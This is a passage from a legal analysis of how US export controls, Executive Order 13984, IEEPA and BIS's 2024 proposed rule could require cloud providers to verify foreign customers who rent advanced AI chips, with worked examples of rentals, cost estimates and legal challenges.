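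Two of the red flags directly concern cloud customers. One is that the seller can't determine whether a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The other is that an IaaS provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS recommends checking who owns a customer and when it was incorporated, particularly if that was after the chip controls began in October 2022. It advises sellers to get a certification of the end user and intended use. It also suggests getting a written attestation from the data center that it has the infrastructure for the servers and that the end user may operate there, ideally confirmed by a site visit or an outside auditor. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts,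 so 10 megawatts can run roughly 8,000 chips, not counting power for cooling.

The most important item for an IaaS provider is in a separate list of best practices, where BIS suggests that chip sellers get an attestation from the provider that it isn't giving companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau access to advanced chips for AI training. The provider can't honestly sign this unless it knows who its customers are, who owns them and something about what they run. A chip seller's wish to avoid liability can therefore lead a cloud company to adopt KYC checks that section 744.6 does not require.

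This red flag covers a lot of lawful business. A provider that rents servers to a Chinese online shop cannot affirm that it has no Chinese users, even if the shop trains no models. The seller then has to ask further questions, but a red flag is not a violation, and the seller doesn't necessarily have to refuse the sale.

This is a patchy KYC system. BIS did not set minimum identity documents for cloud customers or a deadline for verifying customers, and it did not require providers to report customers to the government. Failing to check customers does not in itself violate section 744.6, but knowingly supporting a listed end use does. A provider that already owns its chips may also have no seller asking it for attestations.

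The knowledge standard also gives companies a reason to ask fewer questions, since the answers might require them to apply for a license or stop the work. BIS tries to counter this by warning that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. That warning is most useful when a company has already seen a red flag, and less useful against a small provider that sells computing through an automatic sign-up page and sees little more than a payment card.

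### American staff and foreign providers

Section 744.6 binds a US company wherever its staff work. A branch in Singapore, for example, is part of the same legal person, so the company can't avoid the section by having its Singapore staff sign the contract. A Singapore subsidiary is not a US person, but any American citizens who work there are, and the section covers their employment as well as the contracts they perform.

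The same is true of Americans who work for wholly foreign providers. Under the chip factory controls, BIS exempts individual Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless the company is majority-owned from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The weapons and military intelligence entries have no such exemption. An American engineer at a Malaysian cloud company could therefore violate section 744.6 by setting up servers for Chinese military intelligence. The section would not apply to a Malaysian colleague doing the same work in Malaysia, or to the company itself if it has no operations in the United States. The company could keep its American staff off the project and continue without violating this section.

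BIS has other ways to pressure that company. If its chips are subject to the EAR, changing their use may require a license. BIS also warned in the policy statement that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support the prohibited uses, even if they have not violated the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) pointed out that this could punish companies that lack the required knowledge or have no other connection to the EAR. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compared the threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings outside US jurisdiction. The threat might well lead a Malaysian provider that needs a steady supply of American-designed chips to start checking its customers, although section 744.6 does not require it to.

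### The guidance after November 2026

The May 2025 policy statement is probably still in force. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which covers guidance BIS issued on May 31, 2026, advised data center operators to keep considering the statement when they add clients or capacity. In its summary of the November 2026 remote access rule, BIS announced the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule but did not mention withdrawing the policy statement. Even if BIS withdrew it, the prohibitions in section 744.6 would remain, since the statement only interprets them.

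The statement matters less for large data centers abroad. The remote access rule can require a license there without any evidence of a military purpose, and it has its own due diligence requirements. The older guidance is still relevant to smaller foreign deployments and to services that US persons provide from anywhere, including the United States.

### Two rentals in Virginia

Suppose the Shanghai developer wants the 5,000 chips in Virginia to train a model that identifies warships in satellite images. It sends a project plan to the account manager at the American company's Singapore branch, and the plan names the Chinese navy's intelligence bureau as the user of the finished model. The company now needs a license because it is a US person, the rental is a service, and it knows through its employee that the work may benefit a military intelligence end user. It would still need one if it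 moved the job to Malaysia or used chips not subject to the EAR. BIS would presumably refuse the application.

Now suppose the customer is a Shanghai online retailer that wants to predict which of its warehouses will run out of stock. The American company checks who owns the retailer, asks what the model is for and finds no military customers or other red flags about the model's use. It knows it is helping a Chinese company train an AI model on advanced chips. But section 744.6 doesn't require it to get a license, because it doesn't know of any listed end use and nothing suggests that one is highly probable.

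A developer of general-purpose language models is harder to judge because it may sell the same model to banks, schools and the armed forces, and may not know its future customers when training starts. If it already has a contract with a military intelligence organization and plans to supply the new model under it, the American company should treat the rental like the warship project. If it has only said that it would welcome government business, the case for requiring a license is much weaker. BIS has not said how much military business a developer must have, or how closely that business must be connected to the model being trained, for a license to be required.

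## Executive Order 13984 and the emergency powers law behind it

Export control law gives cloud providers reasons to identify their customers but does not directly require them to do so. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, was meant to lead to such a requirement. It relies on emergency powers that cover services as well as goods, so it can apply even when no chip crosses a border.

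The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), is about hacking, not AI. It says that foreign hackers rent American servers and move on to others before US officials can get records through legal process. Foreign resellers make the hackers harder to trace. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) called this a longstanding "loophole".

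The order does not itself bind any cloud provider. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations, but the department took three years. Until Commerce issues a final rule, providers have no duty under this order to check their customers' identities.

### Identity checks, records and exemptions

Under section 1, the regulations must set minimum standards for verifying the identity of any foreign person who opens or holds an IaaS account with a US provider, and must specify the documents and procedures for verifying lessees and sub-lessees. If a reseller in Singapore leases computing capacity from a US provider and rents it to a developer in Shanghai, the developer is a sub-lessee, so the requirements cover more than the provider's direct customers.

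The provider would have to keep records of:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address;
- how the customer pays, including the bank, card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

Access logs are a continuing burden because they grow for as long as an account is open, whereas a provider can copy a passport once. They may also be the most useful records to an investigator, since a hacker with a stolen passport could pass the first check and still leave a trail of log-ins. The order has providers keep these records but does not call for routine reports to the government, so BIS would have to request them.

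Providers must store the records securely and limit who else can see them. Section 1 imposes no other cybersecurity duties. The Secretary may exempt a provider, a type of account or a lessee after consulting the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence. One possible ground for exemption is that the provider follows security best practices that deter abuse, so a provider could choose to monitor its network for hacking to avoid having to collect customers' identity documents.

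### Cutting off resellers and countries

Section 2 allows Commerce to prohibit accounts or put conditions on them. The order calls these "special measures", the USA PATRIOT Act's term for the Treasury Department's power to cut foreign banks off from American ones over money laundering.

Commerce must first find reasonable grounds to conclude that a person has a pattern of renting US IaaS products for hacking or of reselling products that hackers use, or that a significant number of people in a country do either. It must consider factors such as whether the country has an evidence-sharing treaty with the United States and whether a reseller also has legitimate customers. It must also weigh the harm to American providers' competitiveness and to lawful business.

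The Singapore reseller could lose its account with the Delaware company in this way if its customers kept attacking American networks. Renting chips to Chinese AI developers would not be enough, because the order defines malicious activity as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them.

Commerce also can't require special measures, the order's strongest power, until 180 days after it issues the final identity rules. The delay in those rules has therefore blocked special measures too. The President could remove this condition by amending the order, since the statute doesn't require it.

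### Which providers and customers the order covers

The order defines IaaS broadly. It includes free trials, shared virtual machines and whole physical servers that a single customer rents.

A US provider is any US person that offers such a product, wherever the machines are. The Delaware company would therefore have to check the customers of its servers in both Malaysia and Virginia. The order defines a US person much as ECRA does, so a Malaysian company that runs a data center in Virginia is probably a US person. The Delaware company's Singapore subsidiary, the Irish leasing firm and the Malaysian owner of the building are not.

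The definition of a customer is easier to get around. A "foreign person" is anyone who isn't a US person. If the Shanghai developer registers a company in Delaware and opens the account in its name, the account holder is a US person, and section 1 does not require the provider to verify it. Under IEEPA, the statute behind the order, the test is instead whether a foreign country or foreign national has any interest in the property involved.

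| Account holder | Status under the order | Foreign interest under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | Foreign person | Yes |
| Delaware subsidiary of that company | US person | Probably, through the parent |
| Chinese citizen studying in Ohio | US person | Yes |
| US citizen living in Munich | US person | No, unless someone foreign shares the account |
| American-owned company in Ohio | US person | No |

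The President could therefore extend the order to foreign-owned American companies without asking Congress for more power.

### From a 2015 emergency to the Commerce Department

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. Under section 1701, the President must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The President may then use the statute's powers only to deal with that threat.

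Executive Order 13984 takes "additional steps" under an emergency that President Obama declared on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694. The emergency concerns malicious cyber activities by people outside the United States, and the government has used it mainly to freeze hackers' assets.

Section 1702 contains the powers, and the Supreme Court quotes its main provision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a ruling on tariffs. The President may, among other things, "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" a long list of dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", including its use, its transfer and transactions involving it. The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.

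Section 7 of the order gives these powers to the Secretary of Commerce, as far as they are necessary for the order's purposes. It also allows the Secretary to delegate them within the department, which is how the work could be assigned to BIS's technology office, OICTS.

Section 1705 sets the penalties. The civil maximum is $377,700 per violation, as adjusted for inflation in 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. A customer renting 5,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $21.6 million over three months, so a provider that skipped the required checks on that customer could owe up to about $43 million. Someone who willfully violates a rule can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

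Providers would find it easier to challenge a rule under IEEPA than one under ECRA. IEEPA doesn't exempt Commerce from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could ask a court to set the rule aside without first breaking it. Winning might not bring immediate relief, though. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their own rulings against the IEEPA tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case.

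### Is the order still in force?

The order has outlasted two changes of president. The Biden administration chose not to revoke it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*. In January 2025, Biden took further steps under the 2015 emergency in Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the message sending that year's cyber order to Congress, lists Executive Order 13984 among the amendments to the 2015 order.

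Trump changed the 2015 order again in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). According to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, the government can now sanction only foreign persons under the 2015 order, rather than any person. This changes whose assets Treasury can freeze but does not affect customer checks, which already concerned foreign persons.

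Executive Order 14434, from September 2026, does not affect Executive Order 13984, which does not mention AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the newer order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, executive agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" in their communications where the law permits, but historical documents and the statutory definition of AI stay the same.

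The weaker point is the emergency itself, which ends each April unless the President renews it. Biden renewed it in 2021 and 2024 with notices titled *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Federal Register, 2021, 2024). Trump's amendments of June 2025 would have made little sense if the emergency had lapsed that April. He very likely renewed it in 2026 too, because a lapse would have ended Treasury's cyber sanctions, and if he did, the order is still in effect. A company challenging a new rule would look for the 2026 notice first.

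### Checking Americans to find the foreigners

A rental to the Shanghai developer clearly involves a foreign interest in property. The contract gives the developer a right to use the machines, and Treasury's sanctions rules have long treated contracts and services as property. Courts have generally accepted broad readings of "any interest".

But if the Delaware company rents a server to a bakery in Ohio, and no foreign person has an interest in the contract, IEEPA gives the President no power to regulate it. Yet the company has to check the identities of both customers to tell the bakery from a foreign hacker posing as one.

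The order avoids the problem by requiring checks only on foreign persons, without explaining how providers are to recognize them. The government's best defense is for Commerce to keep the rule in that form, forbidding providers to open an account for a foreign person without verifying that person's identity and leaving providers to work out who is foreign. American banks similarly screen all their customers against sanctions lists, although most are not on any list. The rule would regulate only the foreign transactions, and providers would sort their customers in order to comply with it.

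The government could also cite section 1702(a)(2), which lets the President demand information about foreign-linked transactions and information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main powers. Enforcing the rule arguably requires first knowing whether a customer is foreign.

This argument seems convincing for light checks, such as asking customers whether they are US persons and comparing the answer with their payment card and internet address. But a hacker can lie and connect through an American server. To catch that hacker, Commerce might have to make providers collect identity documents from everyone who claims to be American, most of whom would be telling the truth. Such checks would work best against hackers, but they are also the hardest to defend under IEEPA, because a court could reasonably ask whether a power over foreign property covers millions of purely domestic contracts.

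### Keeping a record and finding out the truth

Section 1702(a)(2) says that the President may require any person to "keep a full record of" a covered transaction, and a company can't keep a full record without creating one. Businesses sometimes object that a power to demand records covers only the records they already have, but that objection is weak here because of this wording. The access logs fit the text too, since the statute lists "use" as one of the covered dealings and each log-in is a use of the rented machine.

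The order's preamble claims authority for "record-keeping obligations with respect to foreign transactions", which doesn't obviously include verifying customers' identities. If a customer types in "John Smith, Toronto" and the provider saves it, the provider has a record of what the customer told it. To find out whether John Smith exists, the provider also needs a document, a database or a video call.

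The government has two answers. First, the statute also lets it demand "complete information", and a false name is not information about the real customer. Second, the government doesn't have to rely on the records provision. IEEPA allows the President to prohibit a transaction with a foreign national and to permit it by license, so Commerce can presumably permit it on condition that the provider verifies the customer first. This answer is stronger because it ties verification to a power that the statute states plainly.

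The Justice Department set a precedent for this approach in 2025, when it brought in rules under IEEPA on transactions that could give China and certain other countries access to Americans' sensitive data. For some of those transactions, US companies must verify their vendors' identities, keep records and meet federal cybersecurity requirements. The government therefore reads IEEPA as allowing it to impose security duties as well as KYC. But those rules apply to dealings with particular countries and people connected to them, whereas Executive Order 13984 covers foreign customers from every country.

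### Newspapers, private messages and the TikTok cases

Congress exempted some subjects from IEEPA. Under section 1702(b), the President may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. The same limit applies to imports and exports of information and informational materials, such as publications, films and photographs, in any format. This second exemption does not cover certain information already under export control, so a customer could not use it to send controlled jet engine designs abroad.

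A cloud account can carry all of these things. A newspaper in Warsaw might host its website on American servers, and a family in Lagos might use American servers for its private email.

Two courts considered the exemptions in 2020, after Trump used IEEPA against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department planned to ban US companies from offering TikTok in their app stores or providing it with internet hosting and content delivery. The government argued that it was regulating business contracts, not users' videos. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington held that the ban would probably regulate both informational materials and personal communications indirectly, which the statute forbids. The government also argued that users' messages fell outside the exemption for personal communications because they had economic value to TikTok. Nichols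 rejected this argument, since almost any message has value to the company that carries it.

In *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by three video creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania also blocked the ban because of the exemption for informational materials. Both decisions were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before an appeals court had ruled on either.

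The TikTok cases are a problem for Commerce because they involved a ban on hosting, which is an ordinary cloud service. If Commerce used special measures to bar everyone in a country from American cloud accounts, it would cut off newspapers and mail servers as well as hackers, and the reasoning in those cases would apply almost directly. A ban on one reseller with a record of serving hackers would be easier to defend, particularly if its other customers could move elsewhere.

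Identity checks are much less exposed to challenge under the law's exemptions. A Warsaw newspaper can publish whatever it likes once it has shown who owns it, and the government never looks at the content. The government can also argue that the exemptions limit only its authority to "regulate or prohibit", while its recordkeeping authority comes from a separate provision. That argument supports a duty to keep records better than it supports a rule that blocks an account until the customer produces a passport. A dissident who has to stay anonymous to publish safely would have the best case that such a rule regulates information indirectly. Commerce could reduce the risk of such a challenge by using its power to exempt types of accounts, such as small web hosting accounts.

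The exemptions probably give the least protection to renting chips for training an AI model. Under some of its sanctions programs, Treasury reads the exemption for informational materials as excluding works that don't yet exist and the leasing of telecommunications capacity. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted the exclusion of works that don't yet exist, partly by deferring to the government's interpretation. Since *Loper Bright*, another court would have to interpret the exemption for itself, but it would still be hard to describe renting 5,000 chips for three months as exporting a publication.

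### What "regulate" means after the tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. The Court held that the ordinary meaning of "regulate", which includes controlling something or directing it by rule, does not include taxation.

Under that definition, an identity check appears to count as regulation. The Supreme Court wrote that each of the nine verbs in the provision authorizes a distinct action for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American cloud company that rents servers to foreigners is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce, and requiring it to verify those customers' identities is a way of controlling it.

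The government had also argued that IEEPA must allow tariffs because they are milder than the bans it permits. The Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from IEEPA's other powers because they raise revenue. A KYC condition raises no revenue, so it seems the government could still defend one as milder than a ban. If Commerce charged foreigners a fee for every hour of computing, however, the fee would have much the same legal problem as the tariffs.

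The ruling gives challengers some help, because the Court said that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". Commerce should therefore also cite its powers to "investigate", to "direct and compel" and to require records, rather than rely on "regulate" alone.

In the same ruling, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can use an extraordinary power. They rejected an exception for emergency laws and counted it against the government that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Similarly, no president before 2021 had used IEEPA to require identity checks across the cloud industry.

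Still, the tariffs involved far more money than checking cloud customers would. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Customer checks also resemble the recordkeeping that sanctions rules have long required, and the three dissenters read IEEPA more broadly than the majority did. Five justices seem unlikely to vote against a modest rule for foreign accounts, although a rule that required documents from every American customer would be riskier. The ruling doesn't settle either case, because the Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

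### A hacking emergency and a Chinese AI developer

BIS's interest in cloud customers has shifted since 2021 from hackers to companies that train AI models. The 2015 emergency is a poor legal basis for acting on the newer concern. Commerce can justify checking every foreign customer as a way of finding hackers, and the records would also show which Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips. But refusing service to a company because it trains AI models, when nobody suspects it of hacking, would not "deal with" the threat Obama declared.

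The government could reply that powerful models find and exploit software flaws, so training one can be preparation for hacking. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this link to seek reports on foreigners training certain large models. The link is plausible for a developer of general-purpose models that write code well, but not for the Shanghai retailer that wants to forecast its inventory.

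The emergency that Biden declared in August 2023 in Executive Order 14105 would suit the purpose better. It concerns advances in sensitive technologies, including AI, by countries such as China, and Biden used it to restrict American investment there. If that emergency is still in effect, the President could issue a new order under it about rented computing, or could declare a new emergency. Either way, IEEPA could cover the rental, which ECRA's controls on items miss. The President could forbid the American company to rent its 5,000 chips in Virginia to the Shanghai developer, even though no chip leaves the building, and could require the company to check its foreign customers' ownership to make the ban work.

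## The proposed customer-identification rule of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, BIS published the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) to carry out two executive orders. Trump had signed the first, Executive Order 13984, three years earlier. President Biden had signed the second, Executive Order 14110 on AI, in October 2023. Biden's order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreigners who train certain large AI models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers. Trump revoked that order a year after the proposal, so some parts of the proposal now have a much weaker legal basis than others.

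### Which companies would have to comply

The duties would apply to any US person that offers US IaaS products, including US companies that only resell another provider's services. A product counts as a US product if a US person owns it or if it operates in the United States.

The proposed rule would treat a US company's foreign branches as US providers, but not its foreign subsidiaries. Companies commenting on BIS's 2021 notice had argued that covering subsidiaries would go beyond the executive order, and BIS agreed in the proposed rule's preamble. A Delaware company would therefore have to check the identity of customers who sign up with its Singapore branch, while a Singapore subsidiary with its own machines and customers would be outside the rule. If the subsidiary sells time on its parent's machines, however, it probably becomes a "foreign reseller", and the parent would have to make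 sure that the subsidiary checks its customers.

BIS also read the definition of an IaaS product broadly. In its view, the definition covers content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, as well as proxy services and domain name resolution services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. It does not cover domain name registration. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition "lacks a coherent and rational scope". The objection has some merit, because the definition requires that customers be able to run software they choose, and customers of a domain name resolution service usually can't.

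### What a provider would have to find out

Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size and risks. It would first ask whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If they are all US persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply to the account. Otherwise the provider would have to collect the details that Executive Order 13984 lists, such as payment methods and access logs, with a few changes. It would have to identify each foreign beneficial owner as well as the customer, and record where they will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction where it is organized. BIS left out the order's national identification number because commenters had persuaded it that verifying such numbers would be unduly burdensome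 and unnecessary.

The ownership test would largely prevent a Chinese developer from avoiding identification by opening its account through a Delaware company. If one person in Shanghai owned 60 percent of that company, the provider would have to identify that person. But the provider might not have to identify anyone if five foreign founders each owned 20 percent, or if the company were a subsidiary of a Chinese corporation with thousands of small shareholders. In both cases, the outcome would depend on whether some individual has "substantial control", a phrase that BIS left undefined and asked the public about.

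According to the preamble, providers need not verify US persons, but the regulatory text requires "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone who claims to be one. A US business would at least have to say who owns it and might have to show a document. These checks on US customers are the part of the Customer Identification Program most exposed to the argument that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't cover purely domestic contracts.

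To verify a foreign customer, the provider could use documents, other methods such as a database search, or both. It would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS didn't list acceptable documents, and the i2Coalition complained that the standards were insufficient. A large provider could keep using its existing system, but a small one could not know in advance whether its checks were good enough. BIS asked whether to mention the federal government's digital identity guidelines, and doing so would probably be the easiest fix.

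The proposed rule is unclear about when verification must happen. It requires a provider to verify customers before opening an account, but it also requires the provider's customer identification program to set the terms on which a customer may use an account during verification. The timing could matter a good deal, because a hacker may need a rented server for only a few days.

The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account, protect them with encryption or similar methods, and limit access to staff who need them. These duties cover the customer's records, and BIS proposed no minimum security standard for the data center. The CIP rules would not forbid any sale, so the American company could still rent the Shanghai developer 5,000 chips once the developer had shown who owns it.

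### Annual certification and the exemption

Every year, the provider would certify its customer identification program to Commerce. It would describe how it verifies customers and how it detects hacking and large AI training runs. It would report how many customers it has, without having to name them, and list its foreign resellers. It would also report the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had failed to verify and the date on which it would shut each one down.

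Under the proposed rule, BIS could require a provider to submit a copy of its customer identification program (CIP) within ten days, request an audit and recommend changes. A newly established provider would have to certify its CIP to BIS before taking its first foreign customer.

A provider could avoid most of these duties by running an anti-abuse program approved by its board or a senior manager. The program would have to identify warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them, for example by suspending an account. When deciding whether to grant the exemption, Commerce would consider whether the provider helps law enforcement with investigations and belongs to an industry group that shares data on attacks. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

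The exemption would be of limited use to a provider with large AI customers, because the provider would still have to file the reports on AI training, which include the customer's name, owners and payment details.

### Cutting off resellers abroad

BIS can't easily regulate foreign resellers, so it proposed to act through their US suppliers. Each US provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers have written customer identification programs with the same identity checks and records. The provider would also have to collect information from them for the annual certification and notify Commerce before supplying a new reseller.

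If the provider receives evidence that a reseller isn't running its customer identification program, or isn't making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller hasn't fixed the problem, or if continuing "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. The preamble describes a stricter version, in which the evidence alone seems to trigger the 30-day deadline.

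The second ground for termination is very broad, since almost any reseller adds some risk. A cautious provider might drop its smaller resellers rather than audit them. The i2Coalition argued more generally that BIS's definition of a provider does not reflect "market realities" about who has access to customer information.

Cloud services can also be resold more than once. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as one that has an account with a US provider, which would exclude a second reseller that buys from the first. The regulatory text omits that limit, so a US provider might be responsible for a foreign reseller it has never dealt with.

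### A startup in Jakarta signs up

Suppose an Indonesian startup wants to rent 64 chips to adapt a language model for customer service. It goes to a Singapore reseller, which sells time on a Delaware company's machines.

1. Before the first sale, the Delaware company has checked that the reseller has a CIP and has notified Commerce.
2. The startup fills in a form. Its two founders, both Indonesian citizens living in Jakarta, own 55 and 30 percent, and employees own the rest. The reseller needs details of the company and both founders, but not of employees with small stakes and no control.
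3. The reseller looks up the startup in Indonesia's company register and asks the founders for their passports. One photo is too blurred to read, so it follows its CIP and waits for a better one.
4. It opens the account and starts recording the internet address and time of each access.
5. Six months later, an investor in Tokyo buys 30 percent of the startup. The startup has to tell the reseller, which then identifies the investor too.
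6. When the startup closes its account, the file stays in storage for another two years.

Commerce would not ordinarily learn the startup's name. If hackers took over the startup's account and used it to attack an American hospital, investigators would want the customer-identification records, but the proposal is unclear about who would hold them. It requires US providers to keep such records and describes them as covering customers of foreign resellers, so the Delaware company may need its own copies of the founders' passports. If only the reseller has the records, American investigators might need help from the authorities in Singapore, and the resulting delay is one of the problems Executive Order 13984 was meant to fix.

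### Reports on foreign AI training

The provisions on AI training would require a US provider to report to Commerce when it knows of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. Knowledge has the same meaning as in the EAR. The provider would have 15 days to file the report, which would name the foreign customer. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US supplier, which would have to pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

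The report would cover the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's methods for protecting the finished model. The customer would also have to disclose security breaches from the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to a model's weights or source code.

BIS gave several examples of who must report. An American company that invests in a foreign startup by giving it computing credits must report if it has reason to believe the startup will use them to train a covered model. If an American cloud company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's building, the cloud company must report, but the building's owner doesn't have to.

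The proposal left the technical threshold to later "interpretive rules". Agencies can usually issue such rules without public comment because they explain existing duties. But this threshold would determine who has to report, and BIS called the determination binding, so a company could reasonably argue that BIS would need to take public comments on it.

Biden's order set a provisional threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, to apply until Commerce set its own. The Shanghai developer's rental would fall well short. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, roughly a sixth of the threshold. The cluster's top speed would be a twentieth of the required speed.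 If BIS had kept the provisional numbers, the rule would have covered only the largest training runs of its time.

Industry feared that the rule would reach much further. SIIA (2024), the trade association for software and information companies, argued that almost any purchase of computing "could" result at some point in the training of a large model, and that providers can see how much computing their customers use and on what kind of machines, but not what they are training. These are good reasons to drop "could result" and to exclude minor adaptations of existing models. A rule could still work, because the amount of computing and the type of machine are enough to identify a customer who might be above 10²⁶ operations, and the provider could then ask that customer about the model.

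### Special measures

To bar or restrict accounts through the order's special measures against hacking, Commerce would have to publish its reasons in an unclassified decision. Each measure would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

BIS seems to have made a mistake in the timing. The order's 180-day delay runs once, from the final identity rules, but the proposed text gives providers 180 days to act after each decision. A reseller that serves hackers would get half a year's warning, long enough to move its customers elsewhere. Under the preamble, however, decisions would take effect 30 days after publication. BIS would need to settle the timing in a final rule.

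### How many firms, and at what cost

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The lower figure for firms includes only a core group of providers. The higher figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them don't sell IaaS.

BIS's low estimate of the cost to the entire industry is hard to believe. BIS assumed that an employee takes 20 minutes to identify, verify and record one customer. At that rate, a provider that signs up a million foreign customers a year would need about 333,000 hours, the full-time work of some 160 people. At $100 an hour, this would cost the provider about $33 million, over a hundred times BIS's low estimate for the whole industry. Automated checks would cost much less, but BIS's analysis doesn't show how much less. BIS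 also put the government's own costs at $409,200, but its inputs (500 notifications, each reviewed by two people for ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour) come to about $1.02 million.

SIIA estimated the cost at $2.5 billion a year. It took the share of revenue that American banks spent on KYC in 2019, about 5.2 percent, and applied it to the US IaaS industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. This is probably too high, because banks also have to monitor payments for money laundering, and a CIP involves no comparable duty. The true cost could easily be above BIS's range but far below SIIA's estimate. Neither estimate includes the business that American providers might lose.

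### The Stored Communications Act

SIIA's most serious legal objection is based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act bars companies that offer remote computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena or court order, unless an exception applies. SIIA argued that the reports on AI training would contain protected information, including names, addresses and payment details, and that neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute.

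The objection has little force against the CIP itself, because collecting and keeping a copy of a customer's passport doesn't disclose anything to the government. BIS could require providers to keep the records, and investigators could then subpoena one customer's file. BIS would mainly have to make clear that its compliance assessments don't give it open access to those files.

The objection is strong against the training reports. The government might answer that IEEPA is also a statute and lets the President demand information about foreign transactions. But IEEPA dates from 1977 and has no provision on customer records held by computing companies, whereas Congress later wrote specific rules for those records. A court would probably follow the specific rules. A subpoena for each customer wouldn't solve the problem either, because those rules allow subpoenas only for basic details such as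 name, address and payment method. The government would generally need a court order to get records about the training run itself.

BIS's better answer is consent, which the act accepts as an exception. A provider could add a contract clause in which foreign customers agree to the reports. SIIA wrote that none of the exceptions is relevant, but it didn't explain why consent would fail. A customer might argue that consent isn't voluntary if the government requires it in every contract. That argument may not succeed, particularly for a foreign AI developer that has lawyers and can choose another cloud.

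SIIA also argued that logging customers' internet addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a device that records the routing of communications and whose use normally requires a court order. This argument seems weaker, because the law on pen registers lets providers record such data to run their services, to protect them from abuse, or with the user's consent. Cloud companies already keep access logs for security.

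### Privacy, false identities and foreign clouds

The proposal would create a legal problem for resellers in Europe. Under the EU's data protection law, a company can rely on a legal duty as its reason for processing personal data only if the duty comes from EU law or a member state's law. A reseller in Munich therefore couldn't rely on the US rule and would need another reason, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse. BIS asserted that the proposal was consistent with foreign privacy obligations, either because the data wasn't protected or because exemptions applied, but it didn't analyze particular laws. SIIA worried that the training reports could undermine the agreement that lets companies move Europeans' data to the United States, because they would give the US government more access to customer data. Keeping passport copies with the European reseller and disclosing them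 only through legal process would address much of this concern, but it would also bring back the delays for investigators.

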